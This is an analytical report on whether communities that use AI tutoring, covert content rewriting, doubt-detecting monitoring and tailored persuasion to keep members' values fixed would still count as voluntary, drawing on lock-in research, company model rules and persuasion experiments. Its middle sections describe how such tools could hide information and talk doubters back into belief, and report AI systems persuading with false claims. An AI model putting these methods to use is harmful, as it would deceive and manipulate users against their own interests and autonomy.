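# Would communities that use AI to keep their members' values fixed still be voluntary?

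## The question and the argument behind it

Religious, ideological and cultural communities have always tried to hand their values on unchanged, and they have usually managed it only in part. Parents teach at home, choose the books, vet their children's friends and settle near people who think as they do. Their control is limited because children grow up and meet outsiders, and because the generation that made the rules dies. Some people who work on AI safety suspect that advanced AI could weaken both limits, so that a community might keep almost everyone born into it, century after century, without using force on anyone. That prospect bears on the old question in political philosophy of how far a free society should tolerate groups that run themselves illiberally. A common answer relies on the members' freedom to leave, but it is unclear what that freedom amounts to if nobody ever comes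 to want to leave.

A scenario that circulated in 2025 illustrates the worry with a congregation of conservative Christian homeschoolers. It assumes that four larger problems have been avoided. First, AI systems do not take over, and they broadly do what people ask of them. Second, no company head or president ends up ruling everyone, and power stays spread among humans roughly as it is now. Third, automation does not leave people poor, because governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Fourth, no central authority decides how closed a community may be. The state neither makes every AI system show its users a range of views nor gives families complete freedom to seal themselves off, and countries keep something like their present rules, under which American parents may already homeschool.

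In that fairly happy world, life outside the congregation becomes more alarming, and shielding children from it becomes easier. AI can produce media tuned to hold attention, and cheap AI labour makes it profitable to study ordinary people and work out how to manipulate them, which today is profitable only when the target is very rich. Parents have reason to want to shield their children from this. AI can also do the teaching, writing and watching that used to exhaust the adults. Secluded children used to grow up without the credentials and contacts that jobs require, but that matters much less when nobody needs a job.

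In one scenario, a pastor asks an AI system how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. The system answers that members who use AI deliberately to defend their faith will grow firmer in it, and that members who don't will lose it. The pastor asks for a plan, and part of the congregation follows the one the system provides. In the year 3000, their homeschool group still meets every week and still teaches that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. Some of the same elders may still be in charge, if medicine has ended ageing.

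The prediction rests on a guess about psychology. Optimists expect that people who thought carefully and had good evidence would want their beliefs to follow it, and that closed communities would then open up. The scenario tentatively assumes that most people, offered a choice between a belief central to their identity and a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were wiser", would keep the belief and find another AI system. Even if few people would choose this way, one congregation is enough to raise the question of whether its members belong to it voluntarily.

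### What "voluntary" might mean

In this report, an *enclave* is a community inside a larger open society that tries to keep its members' values unchanged over generations. It need not be religious. Its *retention* is the share of people raised in it or admitted to it who remain members.

Small differences in retention compound over generations. Suppose that a generation takes 25 years, that members have just enough children to replace themselves, and that no converts arrive. Over the 39 generations between 2025 and 3000, an enclave that keeps 90% of each generation shrinks to under 2% of its original numbers. At 99% it ends with about 68%, and at 99.9% with about 96%. Large families can make up for heavy losses, so a group with low retention can still survive. In *Rationalism, pluralism and freedom*, Norton (2021) discusses the political theorist Jacob Levy and notes that the threat of members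 leaving, or of too few joining, can also push a group to change its rules. A group that loses nobody is free of that pressure, so near-perfect retention helps to preserve its doctrine as well as its numbers. *AI-enforced stability* is near-perfect retention achieved by AI teaching, persuasion, filtering, monitoring and material provision.

People who call a community voluntary may mean any of several things. One is *consent*, an act or agreement by which a person accepts membership and its rules. Another is *endorsement*, a member's continuing approval of the community's values, whether or not the member ever agreed to join. A third is the ability to leave, which has a weak and a strong form. Members have *formal exit* if leaving is legal and nobody uses force to prevent it. They have *realistic exit* if they know of alternatives, can imagine choosing them and can bear the consequences of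 leaving.

A member can easily have one of consent, approval and freedom to leave without the others. A man who joins the homeschool group at forty, after reading its rules, has consented, but he may stop believing a year later. His daughter, born into the group, never agreed to join but approves of everything about it. No law or guard keeps her in, yet if every account she has come across describes the outside world as a ruin, she has little more than a formal freedom to leave. *Voluntary membership* is membership that reflects the member's own will, and the dispute is over which of these conditions, alone or in combination, it requires.

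### Lock-in, local and global

A group that teaches the same thing for a thousand years is a case of *lock-in*, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. Lock-in is global when it holds everywhere and local when it holds in one community.

The fullest treatment of lock-in is by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to a world with very capable AI. They define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then how the feature would turn out, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The definition admits of degrees. It also covers societies whose rulers could change course but never will, like the elders of the homeschool group. The philosopher William MacAskill observes in Forethought's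 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that we miss such societies if we think of lock-in in the everyday sense, as a state with no way out. *AGI and Lock-in* also defines a narrower notion, global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much reduced range and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" in a different sense. It models how a whole population becomes entrenched in confident false beliefs through feedback between people and language models. Nobody in that model intends this outcome, whereas an enclave holds on to its beliefs on purpose, and those beliefs may be true.

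MacAskill imagines a global example, in which a single dominant power wants its constitution to last forever. It builds an AI system that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It gives the system authority over the machines that serve as its army and police, and stores copies of the system in many places. Occasionally it reloads the original version to check that the working copies have not drifted, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a local example, in which a believer uses future brain technology to make himself much harder to talk out of his faith, never undoes the change, and alters his children's beliefs too. A congregation of such families could stay the same while everyone around it changed.

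The three-part argument that AI makes such persistence possible assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The first part of the argument concerns memory. Later generations can read their founders' words, but they cannot ask the founders about a dilemma nobody foresaw. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in great detail could answer in their place. Engineers can protect such a system almost perfectly by keeping many copies, because if random damage strikes each copy independently, the chance that it alters a majority of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. The three authors think people could preserve various goals this way, including reverence for a particular religion.

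The second part is faithfulness. AI systems that run an institution must keep learning, and learning might shift their values. The institution could take hard questions to a freshly reset copy, put them to a vote among copies with different histories, and test its working systems constantly. At the extreme, it could keep them away from any line of thought that might change their values, even if that brought philosophy to a halt. The third part is defence. An institution with unchallenged military and economic power could stop anyone else from disrupting it. Together, the three parts would let an institution pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The thesis is about what is feasible, and its authors say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They are also less sure of the second part than of the other two, because they cannot show that they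 have found everything that might make the systems' values drift.

Only some of this applies to an enclave. It could store its doctrine and consult a faithful interpreter of it, but it could not defend itself in the way the third part requires, because it exists within a larger society that it does not control and survives only as long as that society leaves it alone. An enclave also needs its members to believe in its values, whereas an institution where loyal machines do the essential work can keep its values whatever the people under it think.

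History suggests what can lead people to abandon their beliefs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith because people in freer countries were so plainly richer and happier, and they note that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. They report conflicting evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter. Caplan holds that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Keeping an enclave's values fixed might therefore depend less on immortal elders than on controlling what the young come to believe. MacAskill thinks this control is coming. Parents and rulers may one day be able to choose the next generation's preferences, and a population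 designed to approve of its regime would need no surveillance.

### The argument

A *pluralist order* is a society or world that lets communities with conflicting values each live by their own, under shared minimum rules. Some people who plan for the world after AGI hope for something like this. Ramsahoye links MacAskill's "viatopia", a state of society in which many moral outlooks can flourish, to Robert Nozick's picture of a utopia made up of many different communities. Such an order has to practise toleration. In *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders*, Cohen defines toleration as choosing, on principle, not to interfere with something one opposes and believes one has the power to interfere with.

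Why should it refrain? Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, describes the view that dominated the philosophical literature when he wrote. The state should keep out of a group's internal affairs so long as members have robust rights to leave. If nothing objectively stands in a woman's way and she stays in spite of harsh treatment, the state should infer that membership is worth more to her, all things considered, than an end to the harshness. The inference needs her staying to be evidence of what she values. If AI would have kept her there whatever reasons she had to go, her staying is much weaker evidence. That thought leads to an argument against enclaves that rely on AI-enforced stability:

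1. AI could bring an enclave's retention close to 100% by controlling what its members meet, believe and want.
2. Membership is voluntary only if members who have reason to reject the community's values could come to reject them and then leave.
3. Members whom an enclave holds by these means could not.
4. A pluralist order owes tolerance to illiberal communities only because membership in them is voluntary.

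So these enclaves lose their claim to tolerance.

Even if the conclusion is true and a community has no claim to tolerance, there can still be good reasons to leave it alone, for instance that breaking it up would hurt the people the intervention was meant to help. The argument also depends on "could" meaning the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means only that nobody would stop a member who changed her mind, the second premise requires little of a community, and the third looks false because the enclave uses no force. If it means that good reasons would have a real chance of changing her mind, the third premise looks much stronger, but the second then requires something that many ordinary families and churches may not provide either.

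Each premise has opponents. People who expect AI assistants to be honest and to care about their users doubt the first, because they think most members would sooner or later talk to an outside system that told them the truth and helped them act on it. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would dispute the second. According to Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), he holds that groups may run themselves illiberally and that members who don't like it can leave. Norton also describes Levy's view that people who waive their rights in a group have used their freedom to make a choice. Anyone who agrees with Levy will think the third premise wrong, at least for adults who asked for the filters. The fourth has critics on two sides. According to Norton, Will Kymlicka values toleration only so far as it supports autonomy, and so would not let a group deny girls an education.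 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) reports Jeff Spinner-Halev's argument that a history of oppression by the state can itself give a group a claim to run its own affairs.

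## How AI could bring retention close to 100 percent

Whether AI could bring an enclave's retention close to 100% depends on how people come to leave. A typical leaver meets a serious challenge to what the community teaches, comes to doubt the teaching, and then acts on the doubt. The challenge may be an argument, a fact, or a kind and contented neighbour who should be miserable according to everything the member has heard. Plenty of members never meet one. Of those who do, many find an answer that satisfies them, and many others stay without one because their parents, spouse and friends are all inside.

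The argument about voluntariness concerns people who leave because they reject the community's values, not those who marry out, move away after a family quarrel, or are expelled by elders. People who leave over values generally pass through all three steps, so a community can reduce these departures at any step, and reductions at different steps multiply.

### What each tool does

Religious parents already install web filters, but outside ideas still get in, partly because ordinary filters rely on lists of addresses and forbidden words. These filters miss whatever their makers did not think to list, and a child who reaches a blocked page learns that something is being hidden. A language model could instead interpret each page and rewrite it before it appears. A boy who asked for an encyclopedia article about dinosaurs would get one that was accurate about their teeth and diet but had the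 dates removed, and he would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

An AI tutor can also leave out topics that parents object to without teaching other subjects less well. Parents who didn't want their children to learn about evolution have often had to accept weaker teaching in other subjects, because they had few approved textbooks and teachers to choose from. An AI tutor could teach a gifted sixteen-year-old university calculus without ever mentioning the fossil record.

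Novels, films and songs from outside show sheltered teenagers what life there is like, and that some people enjoy it. A small community has few talented writers, and its young people can tell that the approved novels are worse than the forbidden ones. If AI can write thousands of gripping stories whose heroes share the community's faith, a teenager would have less reason to look elsewhere and a more enjoyable life to give up if she left.

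These tools keep challenges away from members but leave them unprepared for any that get through. A careful community would therefore also have its tutors rebut rival views. A tutor could raise the standard objections and answer each one at an age when the child trusts it. When an outsider later mentions radiometric dating, the child has already heard of it and has a reply. But a tutor cannot rebut a theory without describing it, which exposes the child to an idea the other tools would keep out, and a bright child may find the rebuttal weak.

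Monitoring is meant to catch doubt early. Churches now rely on people for this, such as youth leaders and "accountability partners", to whom members confess temptations and lapses. These people usually learn of a doubt when the member admits it or stops attending. An AI system that read every message and followed every lesson could notice a run of late-night searches, or the same question asked twice in different words. It could then alert the parents or change the next day's lesson.

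A system that detects doubt would also make mistakes. Suppose that 50 of a community's 1,000 members are in doubt, and that the system spots 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 45 doubters and about 47 people who were not in doubt. Being flagged might lead some of those 47 to start questioning their faith.

Once the system has found a doubter, it could try to persuade her out of her doubts. An AI counsellor might have been talking with her since she was four and could continue every evening for a year, whereas a pastor has an hour to spare and knows some of the family history. Researchers have begun to measure how far AI can shift people's opinions, though a faith held since childhood is harder to study than a view on economic policy.

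Monitoring also affects members who have doubts but have not yet acted on them. A woman who thinks the system reads everything she writes will keep her doubts to herself, and so will a neighbor who also has doubts. Neither learns that the other is doubting, and leaving alone is much harder than leaving with a friend.

Material self-sufficiency makes members less likely to have their values challenged, but its effect on those who already doubt is less clear. Work, shopping and paperwork have always brought members into contact with outsiders. A community that lives on what machines produce, and has an AI system deal with banks and government offices for it, can do without most of that contact. In the past, a doubting young man with no recognised schooling might have stayed because he could not earn a living elsewhere. In the world of the homeschool congregation, governments pay everyone an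 income, which he would presumably keep if he left. Leaving would then be easier to afford than it is now, unless the community had persuaded its members to pool their payments. But he would also have less to gain by leaving, because no better-paid job would be waiting for him.

Elders who did not age could go on adjusting the filters for centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, writing for Forethought, suggest that human immortality might help to stabilise the whole world's values even if nobody made much effort to fix them. They name three other conditions. Technology would have to mature, so that new inventions stopped causing upheaval. People would have to be able to align AI systems cheaply and reliably with any goal. Those systems would also have to be equally effective whatever their goal, so that no set of values spread just by making its holders stronger.

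Even if an enclave's elders never died and its AI system reliably did what they asked, the enclave could not stop the society around it from inventing new things. Until technology matured everywhere, the elders would keep facing challenges that nobody foresaw when the filters were designed.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the people who grow up in a community meet a serious challenge to their values, 40% of those come to doubt, and half of the doubters leave. Then 12% leave (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12), and retention is 88%. Now suppose that AI tools cut each figure to a fifth, so that 12% meet a challenge, 8% of those come to doubt, and 10% of the doubters leave. Then about one person in a thousand leaves (0.12 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.00096), and retention is about 99.9%.

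The tools don't have to work perfectly to bring retention close to 100%. If they stop four out of five people at each of the three steps, departures fall by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. Even if they stopped only half the people at each step, retention would rise to 98.5%.

Over centuries the difference becomes very large. Suppose we trace a line of descent from a founder through one child in each generation for 40 generations, or about a thousand years. The line stays unbroken if every person in it remains a member.

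| Steps at which AI cuts the figure to a fifth | Share who leave | Retention | Chance that a line stays unbroken for 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 88% | 0.6% |
| One | 2.4% | 97.6% | 38% |
| Two | 0.48% | 99.5% | 82% |
| All three | 0.096% | 99.9% | 96% |

The three percentages can be multiplied because each is a share of the people who got through the step before, but the calculation also assumes that AI could cut each one to a fifth without affecting the others, which is probably untrue of a real community. Filters mostly keep out casual encounters, so the members who still meet a challenge will tend to be those who went looking for it, and they are likely to be readier to doubt. If 40% of them doubt, as in the community without AI, then 0.48% of members leave, five times as many as originally calculated. Sheltered members might doubt even more readily if they had never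 practised answering a challenge.

Raising 88% to the fortieth power also assumes that every family has the same retention rate. Suppose instead that half the families lose nobody and the other half lose 24% of each generation. Average retention still starts at 88%, but about half of all lines now last the thousand years, because half the families never lose anyone. Old communities have had many generations to sort themselves this way. A strict core may therefore be far more durable without AI than we would expect from the 0.6% figure, and AI would then make less difference to it.

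The 96% figure treats each departure as a separate event, so it is most vulnerable to shocks that hit everybody together. Suppose that every generation also runs a 2% risk of an event that scatters the whole community, such as a scandal about the elders or a leaked archive of everything the filters had cut. The chance of getting through 40 generations without such an event is about 45%, which lowers the chance that a line stays unbroken from 96% to about 43%.

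AI could make shared shocks more likely. A community that used to depend on hundreds of parents, each censoring in their own way, might come to depend on one AI system. If that system failed, or its supplier changed the terms of service, every household would be affected at once.

A community can survive with retention well below 99.9%. If couples average six children and 88% stay, 5.28 children per couple remain, so each generation is 2.64 times the size of the last. A founding group of 200 would pass three million in ten generations if it had enough land and its members married only each other. With six children per couple, the community would not shrink even if two thirds of the children left. At 88% retention, 2.3 children per couple would be enough to maintain its size.

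An enclave that cared only about lasting could therefore let its doubters go. Near-perfect retention matters more for whether membership is voluntary. In a village with 300 people in each generation, 88% retention means that 36 of them leave. Almost everyone who stays knows somebody who left and has some idea of how it turned out, and the next doubter has someone outside to turn to. At 99.9%, there is a three in four chance that nobody in a whole generation leaves. A doubter then has no example to follow and nobody outside to contact, which makes leaving harder and pushes retention higher still.

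A retention rate near 100 percent is not enough to show whether a community is voluntary, because people might stay at the same rate in a community that used none of these tools and was just a very good place to live.

### One honest conversation

A critic of the homeschool scenario thought that it overlooked what honest AI systems would do. If the world has avoided both a takeover by AI and a seizure of power by a few people, people should be free to choose an assistant that cares about their welfare. The critic guessed that nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its user from ever talking to an honest one. Most members would then talk to an honest one sooner or later, out of curiosity or by accident. If an honest assistant judged that a member was in a bad situation, it would be good at helping her out of her beliefs. It could persuade her to keep in touch until they had talked everything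 through, so it would not have to convince her in ten minutes.

The critic's case is stronger over longer periods. Suppose the community guards a member so well that she has only a 1% chance each year of a private conversation with an outside system. Over 60 years, her chance of at least one such conversation is about 45%. If half of the people who had one then left, the community would lose about 23% of its members, nearly twice as many as the community without AI. The long lives that keep the elders in charge would also give every member many more chances to hear other views. Over a thousand years, a private conversation would be almost certain. If half of those who had one still left, the community could keep losses to 12% over a thousand-year life only by allowing about one conversation per member every 3,600 years.

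The critic was not very confident of this, and said it depended on how far people could go in keeping someone away from other chatbots before the law or some other safeguard stopped them.

A defender of the scenario answered that there would be willing customers. A devout man who knows that one of two chatbots will end his faith will probably want the other, and someone would presumably sell it to him. The defender also saw no structural difference between an honest outside chatbot and a dishonest one designed to get the family's savings. The honest chatbot's best method is to build trust and stay in touch, which is also what a swindler would try. If predatory systems are common, parents can reasonably have an AI system monitor every conversation their children have with outside chatbots, and adults may want the same protection for themselves. The honest chatbot might then get only one conversation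 before the monitoring system intervened.

The danger from swindlers is a reason to have a guard that looks for lies, threats and requests for money, but not one that looks for departures from doctrine. The first kind would stop the swindler and let the honest system through, while the second would stop both.

Parents who believe that their daughter's soul is at stake will reject the distinction, because they think the honest chatbot may harm her more than the thief would. But lawmakers could still adopt it, for instance by letting parents use a doctrinal guard on young children and giving every adult the right to switch it off. The critic's prediction would then fail for the children but might well come true once they grew up.

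### What AI companies let a community withhold

The critic's guess that nobody would sell a chatbot of this kind is partly a guess about AI companies, and two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish relevant rules. Both sell access to their models to customers who build services on them and give the models standing instructions. OpenAI calls these customers developers, and Anthropic calls them operators. A congregation that built its own tutor this way would be the developer or operator, and its children would be the users.

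The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks a developer's instructions above a user's and below only OpenAI's own rules. The user may not know what the developer's instructions are. OpenAI aims to give developers broad latitude, on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That may hold for shopping assistants, which users choose for themselves, but a nine-year-old's parents and elders choose her tutor, and they may pick one because it is restrictive.

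OpenAI does set some limits that no developer can lift. It commits to not letting anyone use its models for mass surveillance, for targeted or large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to undermine human autonomy. It is unclear how these limits would apply to an enclave. A father who reads his son's messages is not conducting mass surveillance in any ordinary sense, but elders who had an AI system read every adult's messages in a large community might be. Whether a system that patiently talks a teenager out of her doubts is manipulating her or only teaching her depends on the definition of manipulation.

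OpenAI is more permissive about slanted or partial teaching. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The idea is that a user who wants the model to take a different view of the facts should have to ask openly, so that everyone can see the change. But developers can override these defaults too, and a pupil may never see the instruction her school has given.

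OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, and its rules add safeguards for users under 18. It encourages developers to be as open as it is about the rules behind a model's behaviour, but does not require this. It notes that users can always turn to OpenAI's own consumer products. Those products are in effect the honest chatbot that the critic was counting on, but a teenager can't reach them from a home network that blocks them.

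OpenAI's stated reason for holding back is that training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. The scenario's defender argued similarly that it would be illiberal for AI companies to decide how much reflection and contact with the wider world their customers should have.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to behave. It gives users protections that an operator cannot remove, but an operator may restrict what Claude will discuss as long as there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. For example, an airline may tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take its remarks as advice about delays. A religious school that wanted no discussion of evolution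 would probably pass the same test.

But Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that could do real harm or that they would object to, or manipulate them against their interests. It should also refuse if an operator asks it to withhold information in ways that damage those interests. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude never to lie, even to tell the white lies that most people think harmless, though it may keep its opinions to itself.

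Suppose a twelve-year-old asks the congregation's tutor how old the Earth is. Going by OpenAI's description of its defaults, a school could perhaps instruct the tutor to answer "about six thousand years", unless the safeguards for minors or the company's separate usage policies prevented this. A tutor built on Claude could decline to answer, and could presumably explain what the congregation believes. It should not give the figure as its own view, and if it declined, it should say so. The child would then know that an answer existed elsewhere, as she does when she reaches a blocked page.

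The hardest of Anthropic's rules to interpret is the ban on withholding information from users in ways that damage their interests. A member's parents may believe that keeping geology from her protects her interests, because learning it would make her lose her salvation. A geologist would say that keeping it from her damages her interests. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, so Claude would often have to decide such cases for itself. They also list fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive, which suggests that they would not want Claude to help cut a member off from everyone outside.

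Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as these documents intend. The rules also apply only to these companies' models. An enclave could download a model whose weights are public and train it on its own doctrine, or buy one from a company that competes by telling customers what they want to hear. The critic expected governments and AI companies to find a way to prevent the worst outcomes. The defender thought this might require a ban on AI systems that conform to their users' beliefs, since people would otherwise keep buying them.

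Without such a ban, a community could probably use a doctrinal guard on its children with little more freedom than American parents already have. To keep using it once the children were adults, the community would need either their consent or a legal right to monitor them without their consent.

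## What experiments and present-day communities show

AI could help an enclave keep its members either by persuading doubters or by preventing believers from doubting. Researchers have mostly studied something closer to the first. In a typical experiment, an AI system argues with an adult about a political question for a few minutes, and the researchers measure how much the adult's opinion changes. An enclave's AI tutor would spend ten years or more with a child who trusted it, so we should be cautious about applying these results to enclaves.

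### Changing an opinion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Their four experiments involved 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for the statement, and then rated it again. The conversations typically took about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

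Compared with that group, ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. Among people who had opposed a statement beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. The debaters had picked the topics themselves, had three weeks' notice and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they still raised agreement by about four points less than the AI did.

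The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. Conversations with more checkable factual claims shifted people's views more. This link was about as strong for false claims as for true ones, and participants could barely tell the two apart.

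So AI can defend a doctrine well, at least for the length of a conversation, even when the facts contradict it. But many doubts are not about facts. A counsellor could answer a boy's question about the age of the Earth with forty confident claims about rocks, but it is harder to think of claims that would help a girl who prays every night and feels nothing.

Most of the effect also fades. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The fourth experiment measured donations and showed a similar decline. People who talked to an AI system gave Save the Children 21p more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group, and people who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise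 money for the charity gave 7p more than that group. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

If the effect of a conversation fades, anyone who gets only one conversation with a member, such as an honest outside chatbot, is at a disadvantage. The community's own counsellor could talk to her again the next evening. Nobody knows how much that would help. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it as a question for future work whether repeated conversations might make the effect last or even grow.

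Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did test repeated persuasion, but it was hidden. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21. If the 21-point shift faded as fast as the shifts in the British experiments, about 3 points would be left after ten months.

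The three authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an open attempt to persuade them. But parents can make a homeschooled nine-year-old listen to a tutor they have chosen, and the tutor does not need to hide what it is teaching. She is more like the people who had the open conversation, except that her conversations would continue every school day.

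The hidden argument may also have been weaker than a hidden slant would be in an enclave. People can go for weeks without mentioning an economic policy to a chatbot, but a child's lessons touch on faith and morals all the time. The chatbot in the experiment also argued with people instead of leaving things out the way a filter does.

Large effects are hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI can out-argue the best human persuaders in a study, but sees no evidence of this elsewhere, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now get the technology. Attention may be part of the explanation. Few people would give a campaign 14 minutes of focused conversation unless they were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of exposure may matter more in practice than the skill of each message. An enclave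 already has its members' attention and doesn't have to compete for it as a campaign does.

An AI tutor that had talked with a child since she was four would also know a lot about her, but it is unclear how much this would help it persuade her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting findings on tailored messages. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and others found in 2025 that tailoring made only a small difference.

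Trust may matter more than knowledge. All the persuaders in the 2026 British experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and AI's lead may not hold against people the audience already knows. If so, parents and pastors have an advantage over an outside chatbot for now. But in a community that had raised its children with AI tutors, AI would be among those the children trusted.

### Shaking a belief and protecting one

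People can change their minds about an economic policy without losing much. Conspiracy theories are somewhat closer to a faith, because influential psychological accounts hold that these beliefs meet emotional needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the evidence had not been good or specific enough. They had believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old, which answered each person with evidence chosen for them. A comparison group discussed something unrelated.

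According to the paper's corrected data (2026), whose main analyses cover 2,044 people, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. The reduction was still present two months later, even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

The authors issued the correction because they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and other people had trouble reproducing some of the published figures from the public data. The journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors say their findings survive the reanalysis. The article also reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is a better reason to believe the findings than the authors' statement.

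These results are weak evidence against the homeschool scenario's guess that most people would hold on to a belief central to their identity. A 20% reduction would take a believer from 80 to 64 on the study's 100-point scale, so he would still believe. He would also keep the same friends. A woman who gives up her enclave's central doctrine may lose her relationship with her parents, and few of the study's participants can have had such a reason to resist the evidence.

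The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, reports an experiment in which an AI system argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. On average, the AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it, and came away trusting AI more.

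These participants resemble a member in doubt, since they were undecided and willing to talk. The AI was not dependably more persuasive with them when it was honest, so telling the truth would not be enough to ensure that an outside chatbot persuaded such a member. Arguments against a conspiracy did produce more of the very large changes of mind, and a second conversation also favoured the truth, because later corrections undid the rise in belief. An enclave would therefore have to keep any correction from reaching a member whom its counsellor had reassured, which makes its filters and monitoring at least as important as its counsellor's skill.

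Costello and colleagues also found two obstacles to using AI as a doctrinal counsellor. Models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also almost always refused to promote them. A community whose doctrine conflicted with well-established facts might have similar trouble with a mainstream model, though companies may be less restrictive about religions than about conspiracy theories.

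None of these experiments was designed to keep a belief where it was. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closer. It reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen or weaken their stated political view, or to discuss something non-political. The attempts to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, while the attempts to strengthen one showed no sign of working.

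If religious belief behaved the same way, outsiders could weaken a member's convictions and her own community could not strengthen them again. But people who are already confident have little room to become more so, and an enclave only needs its members to stay confident when they hear objections. The experiment measured certainty, so it would not have shown whether a conversation left a person better prepared for the next argument without making her more certain.

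*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that AI can strengthen a belief after all. When an AI system chose information to fit what a person already suspected, the person became more confident but got no closer to the truth. The two findings may be compatible. Hearing an argument for her own view reminds a person that the view needs support, and she may start to think of replies. If she only comes across facts that agree with her, she has nothing to reply to. If this is right, an enclave that wants to keep its members' values fixed would do better to have AI filter what they see than to have it argue for those values.

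An enclave could also warn its members about outside AI systems. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a little teaching about AI makes people harder for AI to persuade. The enclave could teach its children this way about outside systems but leave out its own.

The participants in the British and the 2024 conspiracy experiments were all adults. Randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 studied pupils and students, but they measured school results. They did not test whether pupils take on a tutor's moral or religious outlook, or whether children who never hear of evolution from their tutor look into it at twenty. To find out, researchers would have to follow children from their first lessons until the age when people usually leave such communities, and generative AI has not existed long enough for that. For now, the claim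 that AI could hold a child's values fixed is an extrapolation from adults' short conversations with unfamiliar AI systems.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s and 1980s many people believed that new religious movements, especially the Unification Church, could brainwash recruits. Outsiders called the church's members Moonies after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. The sociologist Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) examines how people joined, which helps show how well the feared methods worked without AI.

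Wikipedia's article on the book *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a later summary of the rates at which people joined and left the Unification Church. Fewer than 25% of recruits who attended a two-day retreat, the stage critics thought most effective, joined for more than a week, and only 5% were full-time members a year later. Of all who visited one of the church's centres at least once, fewer than one in 200 remained two years later.

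Out of 1,000 people at the retreats, fewer than 250 joined and about 50 stayed for a year. If AI had tripled the number who stayed, as it roughly tripled donations to Save the Children, about 850 of the 1,000 would still have left within a year.

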